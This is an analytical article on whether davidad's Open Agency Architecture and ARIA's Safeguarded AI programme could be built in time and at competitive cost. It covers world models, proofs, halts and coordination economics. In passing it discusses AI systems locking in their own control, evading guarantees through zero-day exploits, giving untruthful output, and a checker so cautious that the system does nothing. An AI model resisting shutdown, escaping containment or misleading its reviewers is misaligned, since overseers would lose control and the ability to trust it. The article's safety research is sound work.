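# Can davidad's Open Agency Architecture be built in time and at competitive cost?

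## What the plan required, and by when (2022 to 2023)

The Open Agency Architecture (OAA) is a plan for building a very capable AI system whose behaviour people can prove to be safe before they switch it on. David Dalrymple, a researcher who writes as "davidad", proposed it in December 2022 in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. In April 2023 Gabin Kolly and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie wrote a longer account, *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, based on discussions with davidad, who proofread it and wrote much of its annex. Most of the plan's published numbers and dates come from this longer account. In March 2024 davidad's Safeguarded AI programme replaced the early draft and he stopped using the name OAA, though he still regards the programme as an open agency architecture.

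Davidad wanted an AI system that could end the "acute risk period" ethically and without causing a catastrophe of its own. He uses the term for roughly the years in which someone could build a catastrophic AI and nobody has a dependable way to prevent it. According to Kolly and Segerie, the plan assumes that training language models on human ratings will not be enough to make them safe, and that researchers will not manage to reverse-engineer an arbitrary neural network. Davidad would have preferred AIs that people could trust as moral agents, but he feared that research towards that goal would not succeed before someone built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. He therefore offered OAA as a stopgap, and timing mattered from the start.

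The name comes from Eric Drexler, who argued in *The Open Agency Model* against handing a large task to one opaque agent. In his model, some AI systems propose plans, others criticise them, and others carry out small, bounded pieces of the chosen plan. The plans are open to inspection. Davidad kept this division of labour and added mathematical proof.

The proof he had in mind was formal verification. A test checks one input, whereas formal verification proves that a network behaves correctly for every input in a stated region (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026, *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*). OAA applies the idea to a policy, a rule for choosing actions from observations. The proof must show that the policy meets a specification (a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable) inside a world model (a formal description of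 how the relevant part of the world behaves). So much of the plan's cost lies in the world model because the proof offers no protection if the real world does something the model leaves out.

### The four steps

The first step is to describe the world, and what people want from it, in a formal language. Language models close to AGI, which davidad calls modellers, would draft the world model from existing science, and human experts would review the drafts. Other AI systems would help people state their wishes in the same language, and would look for situations that satisfy the stated wishes but would appal the people who wrote them. The model has to work at several scales. Kolly and Segerie write that for a robot running a chemistry experiment in a room, the model must include enough chemistry to rule out an explosion, but with no experiment under way it can usually leave out microscopic detail.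 The builders would also need version-control software to manage millions of edits and record who approved each one.

In the second step, the builders search for a policy. They train an AI inside the world model by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards for good outcomes), then run a model checker, a program that tries to prove bounds on how well the policy meets the specification. Because the stakeholders will want different things, the search produces several policies, and a bargaining procedure chooses one under which no stakeholder could do better without another doing worse.

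In the third step, the stakeholders examine the policy with more conventional safety methods, such as deliberately trying to make it misbehave, and vote on whether to deploy it.

Deployment, the fourth step, is temporary. A high-level policy assigns small tasks to narrow agents, each of which must stop when its time is up. Kolly and Segerie give example limits of a week for the high-level policy and a minute for the narrow agents. Davidad had earlier suggested that the founding coalition might set the top-level limit at "some number of decades". The longer limit would take more work, because a specification that keeps people safe for decades must cover a great deal that a one-week specification can leave out.

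### The four hypotheses

Davidad's plan depended on four hypotheses. He thought all four were plausible, and expected that if one proved false, this would become clear before deployment, making the project "a flop rather than a catastrophe". The builders would still lose the time they had spent on it.

The scientific sufficiency hypothesis is that people can build a world model accurate enough for the job and still understand all of it, in the way scientists understand existing science. Kolly and Segerie add that the simulation must also be efficient enough to train a policy on. Starting the model at quantum chemistry reduces the work. It can leave out more fundamental physics because a policy that passes the checks should be too cautious to interfere with a particle accelerator. A later paper that davidad helped to write, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), likewise holds that a world model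 need not be complete, and that the right level of detail depends on the specification and the use. But Kolly and Segerie could not tell how much of the biosphere and human civilisation the model would have to contain, which is probably the largest uncertainty about the size of the project.

The way the model handles uncertainty adds to the cost. Suppose one serious theory puts the chance of an accident under some plan at 1% and another puts it at 4%. An ordinary probabilistic model would weigh the two theories and settle on a single number. Davidad proposed credal sets, which keep the whole range, so that a plan passes only if it is acceptable at the worst point. In symbols, with $C$ for the set of probability distributions and $\varepsilon$ for the risk that the stakeholders will accept, the proof has to establish

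$$\min_{p \in C}\; p(\text{the specification holds}) \ge 1 - \varepsilon.$$

This way, the experts don't have to agree on how likely each theory is, but the modellers must include every serious rival theory and the computer must find the worst case among them. The modellers may leave out the true theory if their set is too narrow, and no useful plan will pass if it is too wide. In 2023 Kolly and Segerie knew of no simulation of any size that used infra-Bayesianism, the mathematical framework davidad chose for this. They also reported a claim by Vanessa Kosoy, one of its inventors, that only three people in the world fully understood her main series of texts on it. That is a difficulty for a project that needs experts from every science to check the result.

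Davidad's deontic sufficiency hypothesis is that a specification made up of conditions humans can understand, mostly prohibitions, would be enough to make existential safety very likely. Nobody would have to formalise all of human values first. He compares this to protecting someone's hearing by keeping the volume under 80 decibels, which doesn't require understanding music. Many of the prohibitions would take the form of boundaries that the AI must not cross, such as the boundary of a person's body. The system could then prevent deaths from violence or pandemics but probably not from cancer, which develops inside the boundary. If the hypothesis holds, the technical work on the specification is modest compared with the work on the world model. The political work may still be substantial, because the stakeholders' wishes will conflict and somebody has to decide who counts as a stakeholder.

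The third hypothesis, model-checking feasibility, is that a checker could prove high-confidence bounds on what a trained policy will do. AI systems would guide the checker's search, which could affect its speed but could not make it accept a false proof. Davidad also requires the proofs to become feasible "soon enough that switching to this strategy would be a strong Pareto improvement" for a coalition large enough to carry out the plan, meaning that every member would gain by switching. Even a technique that worked perfectly would not satisfy the hypothesis if it arrived after the leading developers had better options. Kolly and Segerie's criticisms of the plan, for its cost and its dependence on agreement among the labs, concern a condition that davidad had already included.

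As evidence of progress, they noted that the best methods could verify networks of about a hundred neurons in 2017 and a million in 2022. The gain came from branch and bound, in which the verifier computes rough limits on a network's output and, where these are too loose to give an answer, splits the problem into smaller pieces and tries again. In the worst case, the number of pieces grows exponentially. Progress since then has been uneven. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists test networks with up to 138 million parameters (the adjustable weights, which far outnumber the neurons), though being listed does not mean a network was fully verified. The two networks in the test set specifically for vision transformers, which are related to today's language models, have only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, because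 the contributors shrank them to make verification manageable. Vision transformers also appear in some of the contest's larger test networks, such as image generators. Two people built the second-placed tool over two months with an AI coding assistant, which is mildly encouraging for a plan that counts on AI help.

Contests like this mostly test properties of a single pass through a network, such as whether tiny changes to an image can alter its label. But OAA needs proofs about long chains of actions in a model of the world. In 2023, model checking of reinforcement-learning agents worked only in simple environments, and Kolly and Segerie were unsure that anyone could scale it up within a few years.

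The last hypothesis, time-bounded optimisation, is the one davidad was most sure of. It holds that training can produce capable agents that stop on schedule and do not lock in their own control, for example by making the reward negative if they run past the time limit. He described the result as a shutdown timer, which is weaker than a shutdown button but spares the builders the harder problem of making an AI that accepts correction at any moment. If the time limits are short, the builders must repeatedly review and redeploy the system.

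### The size of the project

Whether the plan was affordable depends on what it is compared with. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* defines the usual term, alignment tax, as the extra cost of making an AI system aligned (reliably doing what people intend) relative to building an unaligned one. The cost can be money, developer time, computing power or lost performance. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, by Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, separates a performance tax, if the safer system does its tasks less well, from a development tax, for the effort and expense of aligning it, and a time-to-deployment tax, for the delay.

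Kolly and Segerie give several indications of the development tax, none of them a budget:

- AI systems would go through about 2 million scientific papers, of which only a handful contain crucial information.
- Humans would check the resulting world model line by line.
- The model's complexity almost rules out Python, so the builders would probably need a new programming language designed for the purpose.
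- That language would have to combine at least seven existing kinds of mathematical model, from differential equations to probabilistic logic programs, in one formalism.

The papers are probably not the bottleneck. At an hour each, 2 million papers would take about 1,000 working years, which a large research organisation could manage even without AI. The effort of line-by-line review is harder to calculate because nobody has estimated how many lines there would be. Davidad cited Google's codebase as a precedent, saying that at least three people have reviewed each of its several billion lines. This shows that review on that scale is possible, but Google's programmers did it over many years and in languages they already knew.

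Davidad agreed that the world model would be one of the most significant science projects in history, but believed it would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. CERN's *LHC the guide* (2018) puts the collider's materials cost at 4,332 million Swiss francs, including 3,756 million for the machine itself, and its total construction cost, with staff, at 6,510 million. Neither total includes most of the roughly 1,500 million spent on the detectors, which came largely from separately funded collaborations. CERN also avoided the cost of digging a 27-kilometre tunnel by reusing one from an earlier accelerator. Running the collider cost about 1,100 million more each year from 2009 to 2012. Davidad did not say which of these figures he had in mind, or whether his own estimate included the computing needed to train and check policies on the finished model.

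A later reviewer of Kolly and Segerie's post found it "very implausible" that a good enough simulation would be as easy to build as the collider. The reviewer understood davidad to require formal verification of everything on the computers involved, which would add a large expense.

Even if davidad was right about the cost, his comparison leaves out time. CERN approved the Large Hadron Collider in December 1994, after a decade of study, and sent the first beam around it in September 2008. A project that started in April 2023 and took the same time, nearly 14 years, would finish around the start of 2037.

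The collider also had no rival that could do the same job sooner and more cheaply. Leike's figures for ordinary alignment work are a better guide to what AI developers were used to spending. He guessed that InstructGPT, OpenAI's early model trained to follow instructions, had cost 5 to 20% as much to develop as GPT-3, the model it was built on. The alignment work on GPT-3 took about nine months, and by the time he wrote, his team could do the equivalent in three. He thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market.

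How much a delay matters depends on how AI develops. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, distinguishes being good enough, cheap enough and early enough. If one AI project can suddenly pull far ahead, a rival system that is twice as capable and half the price still loses if it arrives 100 days later. If AI takes over the economy gradually, over decades, the date hardly matters, and cost and performance determine which system wins. OAA was a bet that no project would suddenly pull ahead, or that a coalition could hold this off.

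### The roadmap

In the annex to their post, Kolly and Segerie give a four-stage roadmap, which they present as the ambitious version, with everything going as fast as possible.

| Stage | Target date | What had to happen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Third quarter of 2023 | First academic experiments, including work on the new modelling language, a toy world in the style of the video game *Super Mario*, and language models trained to write formal models or to guide a model checker |
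| 2 | Fourth quarter of 2023 | AI companies start their first projects |
| 3 | Late 2024 or 2025, and no later than 2028 | The companies formally agree to increase their investment in OAA together |
| 4 | By 2029 | An international consortium to build OAA, with planning to begin in 2024 |

The early deadlines were very tight, with the first experiments due within about five months of publication and industry due to join the following quarter. The annex calls the third stage "the critical thing". It depended more on credibility than on mathematics, and davidad expected to need a public manifesto with famous signatories, introductions to chief executives, and respected people already working on the idea inside the companies. He thought a joint programme was natural because different labs were good at different parts of the design, much as many countries contributed to the International Space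 Station.

The 2029 date reflected a judgement about the competition rather than an estimate of engineering time. Davidad wanted the consortium in place by then so that people who favour rapid AI progress would not experience it as a slowdown. The consortium, the roadmap's fourth stage, is meant to build OAA, but the roadmap gives no date for a finished world model, a verified policy or a first deployment. Kolly and Segerie judged the plan impossible with the AI of 2023 and expected the heavy work to wait for near-AGI models that could write the world model but were not yet dangerous. The builders would have to finish between the arrival of those models and the arrival of AGI, and nobody involved had estimated how long that interval would last.

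## The objection from cost and speed, and the replies (2023 to early 2025)

Kolly and Segerie liked much of the plan, but the first of their criticisms was that it would cost too much and take too long. They make the objection in a few lines, and it has four premises:

1. Building an AI system this way costs more and takes longer than building one in the usual way.
2. The builders need near-AGI models, so they cannot do most of the work until AGI is close.
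3. The major labs would have to agree to stop developing ever larger models for at least a year, or longer if the simulation needs a great deal of computing.
4. If AGI arrives sooner than expected, or the labs cannot all agree, the plan could fail quickly.

### How long the labs would have to stop

The length of the halt depends on two intervals. Let $G$ be the gap in months between the arrival of AI helpers good enough to do the building and the arrival of dangerous systems, if nobody stops. Let $B$ be the number of months the build takes once the helpers exist. Every lab near the frontier then has to stop for at least

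$$H = \max(0,\; B - G)$$

months. Some invented numbers show how this works. If $G$ is 6 and $B$ is 12, the labs have to stop for 6 months. If $B$ is 36, they have to stop for 30. Kolly and Segerie's minimum of a year amounts to a guess that the build would take at least a year longer than the gap.

Davidad's main answer on cost was that AI would do most of the modelling, which reduces $B$. But the labs could use the same AI systems to develop the next generation, which reduces $G$ too. If these systems speed up the build by a factor $s$ and AI development by a factor $r$, the halt becomes $B/s - G/r$. The table starts from the same invented figures, a 36-month build and a 6-month gap.

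| What the helpers make three times faster | Build (months) | Gap (months) | Halt (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36 | 6 | 30 |
| The build only | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| The build and AI development | 12 | 2 | 10 |
| AI development only | 36 | 2 | 34 |

Helpers that speed up both kinds of work by the same factor shorten the halt but don't remove it. To avoid it in this example, they would have to speed up the build six times as much as they speed up AI development.

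People have to review the world model, which also limits how much AI can shorten the build. Davidad wanted AI assistants to help the reviewers, but he warned that language models are often untruthful and that reading their output is no substitute for understanding the formal model. If human review takes 12 of the 36 months and cannot be sped up, the build takes at least 12 months. With a gap of 6 months, the halt would then have to last at least 6 months, however good the AI assistants are.

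The builders could save time by starting early, since mathematicians can work on the modelling language without near-AGI models. Each month of work finished in advance takes a month off $B$. This was the best argument for funding the research in 2023, but by the start of 2025 little of it was ready. One of the article's two authors reviewed the early research projects for LessWrong's yearly review of older posts. The author reported that work on the mathematical foundations was under way and that language models could more or less write simple formal models, but that nobody had trained a language model to guide a model checker or built the toy *Super Mario* world. A commenter who had studied infra-Bayesianism under Vanessa Kosoy for half a year had no idea what an infra-Bayesian *Super Mario* could be, and reported that Kosoy couldn't guess either. The author called the complete lack of prototypes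 the "number one concern" about recommending such agendas to policymakers.

### Whether the helpers would come before the danger

The example assumes that useful helpers arrive before dangerous systems do. Kolly and Segerie doubted this and called it their main technical crux. They thought an AI able to write the world model would have to be more capable than one able to publish papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They took the ability to publish there as the threshold for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems and progress accelerates uncontrollably. If they were right, $G$ is zero or negative.

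If $G$ is zero, the labs have to stop for the whole build. A negative $G$ is worse, because a halt early enough to prevent the danger would also stop anyone from developing the helpers. The labs would have to build systems past the threshold, keep them contained, and agree not to use them to build stronger ones. Davidad accepted part of this in August 2023, when he wrote in *A list of core AI safety problems* that the plan would need dangerous capabilities. He said the builders should keep superintelligent systems in a sealed computing environment and take out only plans that pass the checks.

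Davidad also had a reason to expect the helpers sooner than Kolly and Segerie did. In a comment under the original proposal, he wrote that the modelling step would mostly consolidate science that was already understood, and that the later search for a policy was the step that needed much-faster-than-human ingenuity. A model might then be able to formalise textbooks before it could do original research on AI. Kolly and Segerie thought that models would be able to help with alignment research well before they could create this world model, and that OpenAI's plan to hand the alignment problem to AI systems might therefore be more realistic. Neither side had an experiment to show which ability would come first.

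Another reader posted a sceptical review under Kolly and Segerie's article, also for the yearly review. The reviewer had talked with davidad in person and found him much more optimistic about getting useful work out of existing models such as GPT-4. They disagreed, for example, about whether AI systems made before mid-2024 could run a Tesla factory without human help for a year at more than a tenth of its normal productivity, which the reviewer strongly doubted. If davidad was right, the helpers were closer than they looked and $G$ was larger. But the reviewer noted that the builders would still have to prove the finished system safe.

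In the comments under davidad's 2022 post, Jacob Cannell compared OAA with *LOVE in a simbox*, his own earlier proposal to train AI agents in simulated worlds until they cared about humanity. He described his proposal as the nearer-term option, streamlined to keep the alignment tax as low as possible, but he was "already worried we don't have enough time" even for that. He said he would be surprised if no AI surpassed humans within five years.

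### What the extra cost would buy

One commenter on Kolly and Segerie's article guessed that the simulation would take closer to 60 years than 6. Another objected to the claim that the model "only" has to cover quantum chemistry and the levels above it. This commenter, who had years of experience in the field, wrote that simulating the motion of atomic nuclei in a cube one nanometre wide can occupy hundreds of processor cores for days, and that such methods still cannot reliably predict whether a material will be a superconductor.

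Someone replied that a specialised AI could take over these calculations, much as AlphaFold did for protein shapes. Others pointed out that the world model is a coarse description, which can usually leave atoms out. The second reply is fair for plans that use familiar technology. It is weaker where a superhuman AI would have most to offer, such as inventing a material or a tiny machine that depends on subtle physical effects, because the checkers would have to do the extra work of modelling those effects before they could approve the plan.

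A third commenter asked about ordinary software. An AI could break even a modest guarantee, such as being able to see which program is running on your computer, by exploiting a zero-day, a flaw that the software's makers don't know about. To prevent this, either the world model has to include every such flaw, or the builders have to verify the computer's hardware and software, and the commenter doubted that verified computers would be anywhere near as cheap as ordinary ones. Another reader suggested having the checker reject any action it cannot show to be harmless, so that nobody has to prove the computer free of flaws. The commenter agreed that this would be easier, but expected nothing competitive soon. A checker that cautious would also forbid many useful actions, so in Leike's terms it would lower the development tax but raise the performance tax.

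Davidad did want a verified computing environment for the AI itself. *A list of core AI safety problems* cites HACMS, an American military research programme, as proof that a secure one is possible. He conceded that extending this to AI hardware would take a lot of engineering, but thought the result need not be much slower. If so, the containment is mostly a one-off cost. However, the verification covers only the machines that hold the AI, not the other computers its plans might affect.

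The sceptical reviewer doubted that the system would be useful enough to justify all this. The reviewer rejected the comparison with the Large Hadron Collider and found it implausible that anyone could build and run a provably safe robot factory by these methods, which the reviewer considered roughly the minimum a useful AI should manage. The reviewer also asked how the plan would handle household robots, or AI-written software that people run on their own machines. Most of the technical work so far had gone into mathematical foundations. The reviewer would have preferred small prototypes that tested the doubtful assumptions, expected these prototypes to fail, and saw that as a reason to build them early.

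Davidad considered more modest tasks as a fallback. In an Alignment Forum comment collected in *All of davidad's Comments + Replies*, he wrote that the most likely failure was a system that does nothing because no useful action passes the checks. But he thought people could probably specify some valuable jobs without causing this. His example was robots that install solar panels without harming animals or permanently altering existing structures, and that talk to people only from a tightly structured script. He acknowledged that such jobs might not be enough to end the acute risk period.

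### Keeping every lab in

The sceptical reviewer doubted that the labs would accept the tax even if every technical part worked. Davidad had already responded to this sort of doubt in the annex to Kolly and Segerie's post, arguing that leaders would find it easier to join a coalition than to keep racing if they could see how the coalition would govern the resulting AI, and if everyone would be better off than they are now. OAA's bargaining step is meant to give every stakeholder this assurance. He said the argument depends on leaders believing that the race carries a real chance of existential catastrophe even for the winner. He was more optimistic than some that many leaders already believed this and that others would come to believe it.

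This explains why labs might form a coalition better than it explains why they would stay in one. Davidad compares the shared plan with a race in which everyone is running. But a lab that left the coalition after the others had stopped racing would have a much better chance of winning than it would in that race.

Davidad had a different answer for defectors. *A list of core AI safety problems* includes the danger that someone else deploys an unsafe superintelligence first, and his solution is a limit on training compute that is in effect global and enforced by monitoring. He thought this could work because dangerous capabilities seemed, for the time being, to need large amounts of hardware, which governments can control as they control other dangerous materials. If a lab further trains an older model, the compute that went into the older model also counts towards the limit, so the lab cannot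 stay under it by splitting one large run into several small ones. With this enforcement the plan no longer needs every lab's consent, but its builders have to get an international agreement among governments before AGI arrives.

Davidad's point that different labs could build different parts matters for speed as well as politics. Teams can work partly in parallel, but the modelling language has to come before the finished world model, the model before a policy can be trained, and the policy before the proof. Secrecy would slow them further. In a reply to a reader, Kolly wrote that the formal models probably shouldn't be public, because outsiders might steal them, and that keeping them private makes it harder to coordinate internationally and to bring in many researchers.

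His other reassurance, that a failed attempt would be a flop and not a catastrophe, doesn't address the fourth premise because it applies only when the project fails its own checks. Kolly and Segerie also credited the plan with not setting off an AI race if it fails. But a rival who builds AGI while the coalition is still working on its world model can cause a catastrophe even if the coalition's project has not failed.

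### Cheaper versions

One way to lower the cost is to keep the plan's structure and drop the most expensive parts. In May 2023 the AI Objectives Institute, a non-profit, published *Roadmap for a collaborative prototype of an Open Agency Architecture*. The institute accepted that OAA might carry a significant alignment tax, and that some major labs might find the tax too burdensome and take a riskier path unless all of them committed to OAA. It hoped a working prototype would make those commitments easier to get.

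The prototype would help institutions make decisions, for example about how to divide a public budget. The possible decisions are all the ways $f$ of assigning money to a set $X$ of proposals without exceeding the budget $b$:

$$\sum_{i \in X} f(i) \le b.$$

A language model would translate a plain description of the problem into constraints. In the simplest version, the world model is a council of experts who write down what they expect from each option. Participants then say how much they care about features such as fairness, and a bargaining procedure picks the outcome. The institute left simulation, model checking and time-limited agents to other projects. A program can guarantee that the chosen budget adds up, but nothing guarantees that the experts' predictions are right. The prototype would therefore test how well people can state their wishes and bargain over them, but it would not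 resolve the doubts about proof.

A commenter under Kolly and Segerie's article wanted to keep the simulation but relax the standard of proof. They thought that davidad was aiming for more than 95% confidence, which would take infeasible rigour, and that a less precise world model could give about 80%. The builders would test the AI in many different simulated worlds to check that its good behaviour didn't depend on the details of any one. This is much cheaper, but it doesn't protect against situations that none of the simulated worlds contain.

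The Gaia Network, presented in December 2023 as a "practical, incremental pathway" to OAA, would build the world model gradually from many linked probabilistic models, each useful in its own field, so nobody would have to pay for the whole model in advance. But there may never be a single finished model that people have reviewed in full, and a proof based on a partial model doesn't cover what the model still lacks.

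Constructability, from April 2024, gives up formal proof altogether. It proposes having AI systems write a very capable AI as ordinary, readable code, so that people can inspect it as they would any other program. The reviewer of the 2023 article suggested that davidad's plan might "decay gracefully" into something like this, with normal software engineering in place of formal verification. People could then understand how the system works, which they can't do with a large neural network, but their tests would cover only the cases they thought to try. The approach still needs very capable AI to write the code, so it doesn't avoid the late start.

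### The odds that its supporters gave

In the discussion of *A list of core AI safety problems*, a reader wondered whether researchers would finish the mathematics in time and whether the resulting algorithms would be efficient enough for such an ambitious project. Davidad replied that this was "basically correct". He described OAA as a research agenda with a story about how the results would fit together, and wrote that "even I think it's only about 30% likely to work in time". A supporter commenting in Kolly and Segerie's article, who had spent more than 20 hours discussing the plan with him and intended to put time and money into it, gave it a 10 to 20% chance of becoming a credible alternative to scaled-up language models within a couple of years.

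By early 2025, the author who reviewed the article still thought davidad's plan was the only one that could produce an AI powerful enough to end the acute risk period, but thought it was "probably not going to happen in time". International coordination had proved an even bigger bottleneck than the author expected. However, the author thought davidad had almost reached the roadmap's third stage, because he had won government funding and published a manifesto with famous signatories. That assessment seems generous, because the labs had not formally agreed to invest more.

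The first premise still holds after the replies, since davidad disputed the size of the cost but not its existence. The second still holds for most of the work, though people could do the mathematics early. The third is less secure. Some halt is likely unless AI helpers prove far better at formalising science than at AI research, but no calculation supported the figure of a year. Compute limits could in principle prevent one unwilling lab from defeating the plan, which weakens half of the fourth premise. Davidad had no comparable answer to the other half, that AGI might come too soon.

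## What ARIA's £59 million changed (2024 to autumn 2025)

In 2024 the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research for the British government, committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme directed by davidad. The programme's thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), kept OAA's world models, specifications and proofs but applied them to one kind of job at a time, such as balancing an electricity grid, managing a supply chain or optimising clinical trials.

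### From one world model to many

Each job would have a gatekeeper, an AI system that predicts the real-world effects of another AI's actions and lets that AI act only within agreed limits. A gatekeeper needs to model only the parts of the world that matter to its job. For an electricity grid, these might be the power stations, lines and demand. The builders would no longer have to decide in advance how much of the biosphere and human civilisation to describe, which was the largest uncertainty about the cost of OAA.

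They would adapt frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Some would help human experts write the world model and the specification. Others would search for a proof and write it up as a certificate, which a simple, formally verified program could check. A further training process would turn a frontier model into a controller that is easier to verify, for example by pruning its network. A typical certificate would show that if condition $A$ holds at time $t_0$, the probability of $B$ at time $t_1$ stays within a given range. For a power grid, $A$ might be that supply and demand start within normal limits, and $B$ that there is a blackout within the hour.

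Two features of the design could limit the performance lost to safety checks. The checker can run while the controller is operating, so nobody has to prove in advance that every possible situation is safe, which can take an exponential amount of computing. If the main controller fails the check, the system can switch to a backup that performs less well but has guarantees covering a wider variety of situations, so it would sacrifice performance only some of the time. This partly answers the worry that a strict checker would forbid most useful actions, but davidad had no measurements of how often the backup would have to take over.

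He also relaxed the standard of proof. The revised thesis accepts some methods that are only asymptotically correct, provided that the builders also train them against deliberate attempts to find failures. Such methods may be more practical than strict proofs. Their estimates approach the right answer as the computer does more work, but may still be wrong by an unknown amount when it stops.

The choice of domains reduced the cost further. Davidad wanted applications where scientists already understand the system, can measure it in enough detail, and can predict it despite tiny differences in the starting conditions. These systems should be difficult because "there's just a lot of moving parts". He also wanted problems that range in size from almost trivial to impractical, so that researchers could start small. These choices make early success more likely, but success with a well-understood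 grid would be weak evidence that the method works for inventing new materials or in other areas where the science is unsettled.

The programme narrowed the world model for each job but kept the mathematics needed for a much larger one. Kolly and Segerie had listed seven kinds of mathematical model that the modelling language would have to combine, and an appendix to the thesis lists 17. Davidad still wanted to connect the separate models, because a lockdown changes the demand for electricity and a new vaccine changes the course of an epidemic.

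### Whether the guarantees could pay for themselves

Dalrymple expected guarantees to be commercially valuable where companies want to use AI but cannot rely on it. He wanted the programme to end with a demonstration that beat existing operations on performance and robustness in at least one domain where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds. If nobody will let an ordinary AI system run the electricity grid, a verified system would not have to compete with a cheaper AI there, so the alignment tax might be zero or even negative.

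This argument works for a grid operator, who compares the verified controller with the software already in use, but a company that makes frontier models compares it with what those models could earn in other uses. For the company's comparison, davidad set a much lower target, which a forum commenter summarised as 5% of the economic value of unconstrained AI. The commenter saw this as a 95% tax on safety, doubted that the approach would attract enough people to spread by itself, and thought it would probably need worldwide enforcement.

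The thesis gives the 5% figure as a minimum, and only for a limited period. Davidad wanted to show that safeguarded AI could end the acute risk period in under 15 years, while earning more than 5% of what unconstrained AI could earn "along the way". After that, people could use the full potential of superhuman AI.

How large the sacrifice is overall depends on how long the period lasts. If $a$ is the share of AI's value that people still receive during the first $T$ years, and they receive all of it afterwards, the share they keep in total is

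$$V = a\,(1-\gamma^T) + \gamma^T, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1}{1.0533}.$$

Here $\gamma$ is a discount factor, which makes money next year worth less than money now. Davidad based it on the US Federal Reserve's interest rate at the time, 5.33%. The table applies this formula to his target and to three points in his chart.

| Case | Years ($T$) | Value received meanwhile ($a$) | Total value kept ($V$) |
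|---|---|---|---|
| How he thought people saw the approach in 2024 | 30 | 3% | 23% |
| The limits of his target | 15 | 5% | 49% |
| How he hoped people would see it after the programme | 13 | 6% | 54% |
| What he hoped would then be true | 10 | 20% | 68% |

An appendix uses 16.9% instead of 20% for the last case, which lowers the total to 66%. In both versions, most of the value comes from the years after the restrictions end. Compared with the limits of the target, quadrupling the share to 20% would raise the total by 8 percentage points, while finishing five years sooner would raise it by 13. The economic case for the programme therefore depends heavily on speed, which Kolly and Segerie had identified as OAA's weakness.

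Davidad then used these totals in a game with two players, who each choose between safeguarded AI and the mainstream route. Suppose one of them has chosen the safe route. If the other joins, they keep $V$, unless an accident happens anyway, with probability $q$. If the other defects, they almost certainly win the race and get the full value, 1, unless their own AI causes an accident, with probability $p$. Leaving out some small terms, joining is better when

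$$V(1-q) > 1-p.$$

Davidad's chart assumes a 50% chance of an accident on the mainstream route, so $V$ must be more than about a half if the safe route is nearly free of accidents. This agrees with his chart, where cooperation is a rational option if the period lasts no more than about 14 years. Between 14 and 25 years, both players would be better off cooperating but each has a reason to defect (a prisoner's dilemma), and beyond 25 years they would rather race.

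This is a better answer to the problem of defectors than the one davidad gave in 2023. It accepts that a lab leaving the coalition would probably win, and relies on the lab's fear that winning would lead to an accident. But that fear has to be strong. If the lab's leaders put the risk of an accident at 10%, they would do better to defect unless the restrictions ended within about two and a half years, even if 20% of AI's value came in during the restrictions. Davidad's sensitivity analysis also shows a prisoner's dilemma when the risk is low. The discount rate matters too. In his best case, investors who want a return of 15% a year would keep only 40% of the value if the lab cooperated, which is too little to make cooperation worthwhile even at a 50% risk of an accident.

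Even when the condition holds, cooperation is only one of two stable outcomes. Davidad calls this a stag hunt, after a game in which two hunters can catch a stag together, but each will go after a smaller animal if he expects the other to. A lab that expects its rivals to race would still do better to race. The forum commenter was therefore right that the earnings alone would not be enough, although a 95% loss for up to 15 years is much smaller than a permanent one.

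### Where the money was to go

ARIA divided the programme into Technical Areas (TAs) and funded them through separate calls. It later cancelled the machine-learning area and reused its number for applications, so "old" in the table marks the original numbering. The theory and platform budgets come from Innovate UK Business Connect's *Safeguarded AI* (2024) and its *ARIA* (2025). The budget for the planned second phase of applications comes from Funds for Companies, a grant-listing site. The other budgets come from ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* and ARIA (2025).

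| Area | Budget | Dates and teams |
|---|---|---|
| Theory (TA1.1): the mathematics of the modelling language | Up to £3.5m for the first year | Call in April and May 2024; 22 projects |
| Applications (old TA3): requirements, data and benchmarks for real uses | £5.4m, then a planned £8.4m | Nine teams, announced in April 2025 |
| Sociotechnical integration (TA1.4): law, governance and collective decisions | £3.4m | Applications due in January 2025; six teams |
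| Platform (TA1.2 and TA1.3): the software and its interfaces | £14.2m | Call from February to April 2025; three to six teams expected |
| Machine learning (old TA2): AI that writes models, finds proofs and trains controllers | £18m for the second phase | Up to five teams to write proposals; applications to host the whole effort due on 1 October 2025 |

These figures add up to £52.9 million, which would have left £6.1 million for everything else, including further years of theory and the proposal-writing phase of machine learning.

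£59 million is about 65 million Swiss francs (at 1.1 francs to the pound), or 1% of what it cost to build the Large Hadron Collider. If OAA's world model cost even a tenth as much as the collider, ARIA's budget would cover only about a tenth of it, which is another reason the programme had to start with single domains. Leading AI companies were spending billions of dollars a year, so ARIA could not have paid for a competing frontier model. The plan in the thesis was to adapt existing models instead.

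The £18 million for machine learning was the largest single grant. Dalrymple intended this work to answer the objection that a provably safe system would not be economically competitive. The researchers were to train a controller for a complex system in simulation, prove bounds on its safety, and show that it performed better and was more resilient than uncertified alternatives. This would have been the programme's most direct test of the alignment tax.

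Davidad wanted one institution to do all of this work, under secure conditions and a board whose sole mission was to ensure that the benefits substantially exceeded the risks. He wanted the security because he thought the same methods would make AI easier to misuse. ARIA (2025) invited applications from new founding teams and from existing organisations that would create a non-profit for the purpose. This arrangement gave the programme more control than the original roadmap, in which AI companies would run their own projects, but gave those companies less of a stake in the result. One of davidad's unresolved questions was whether ARIA could attract strong enough people in this area to the UK.

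### Progress by autumn 2025

The co-author who reviewed Kolly and Segerie's article around the turn of 2025 thought the project was behind on its technical work but otherwise on track. Davidad had done much better than expected at ARIA, where he had won $74 million over four years, assembled a large team of mathematicians and recruited Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, as scientific director. The co-author thought Davidad had skipped the roadmap's first two stages and would now carry them out from inside ARIA. But most of the early experiments had not been done, and the co-author doubted that the plan would work in time.

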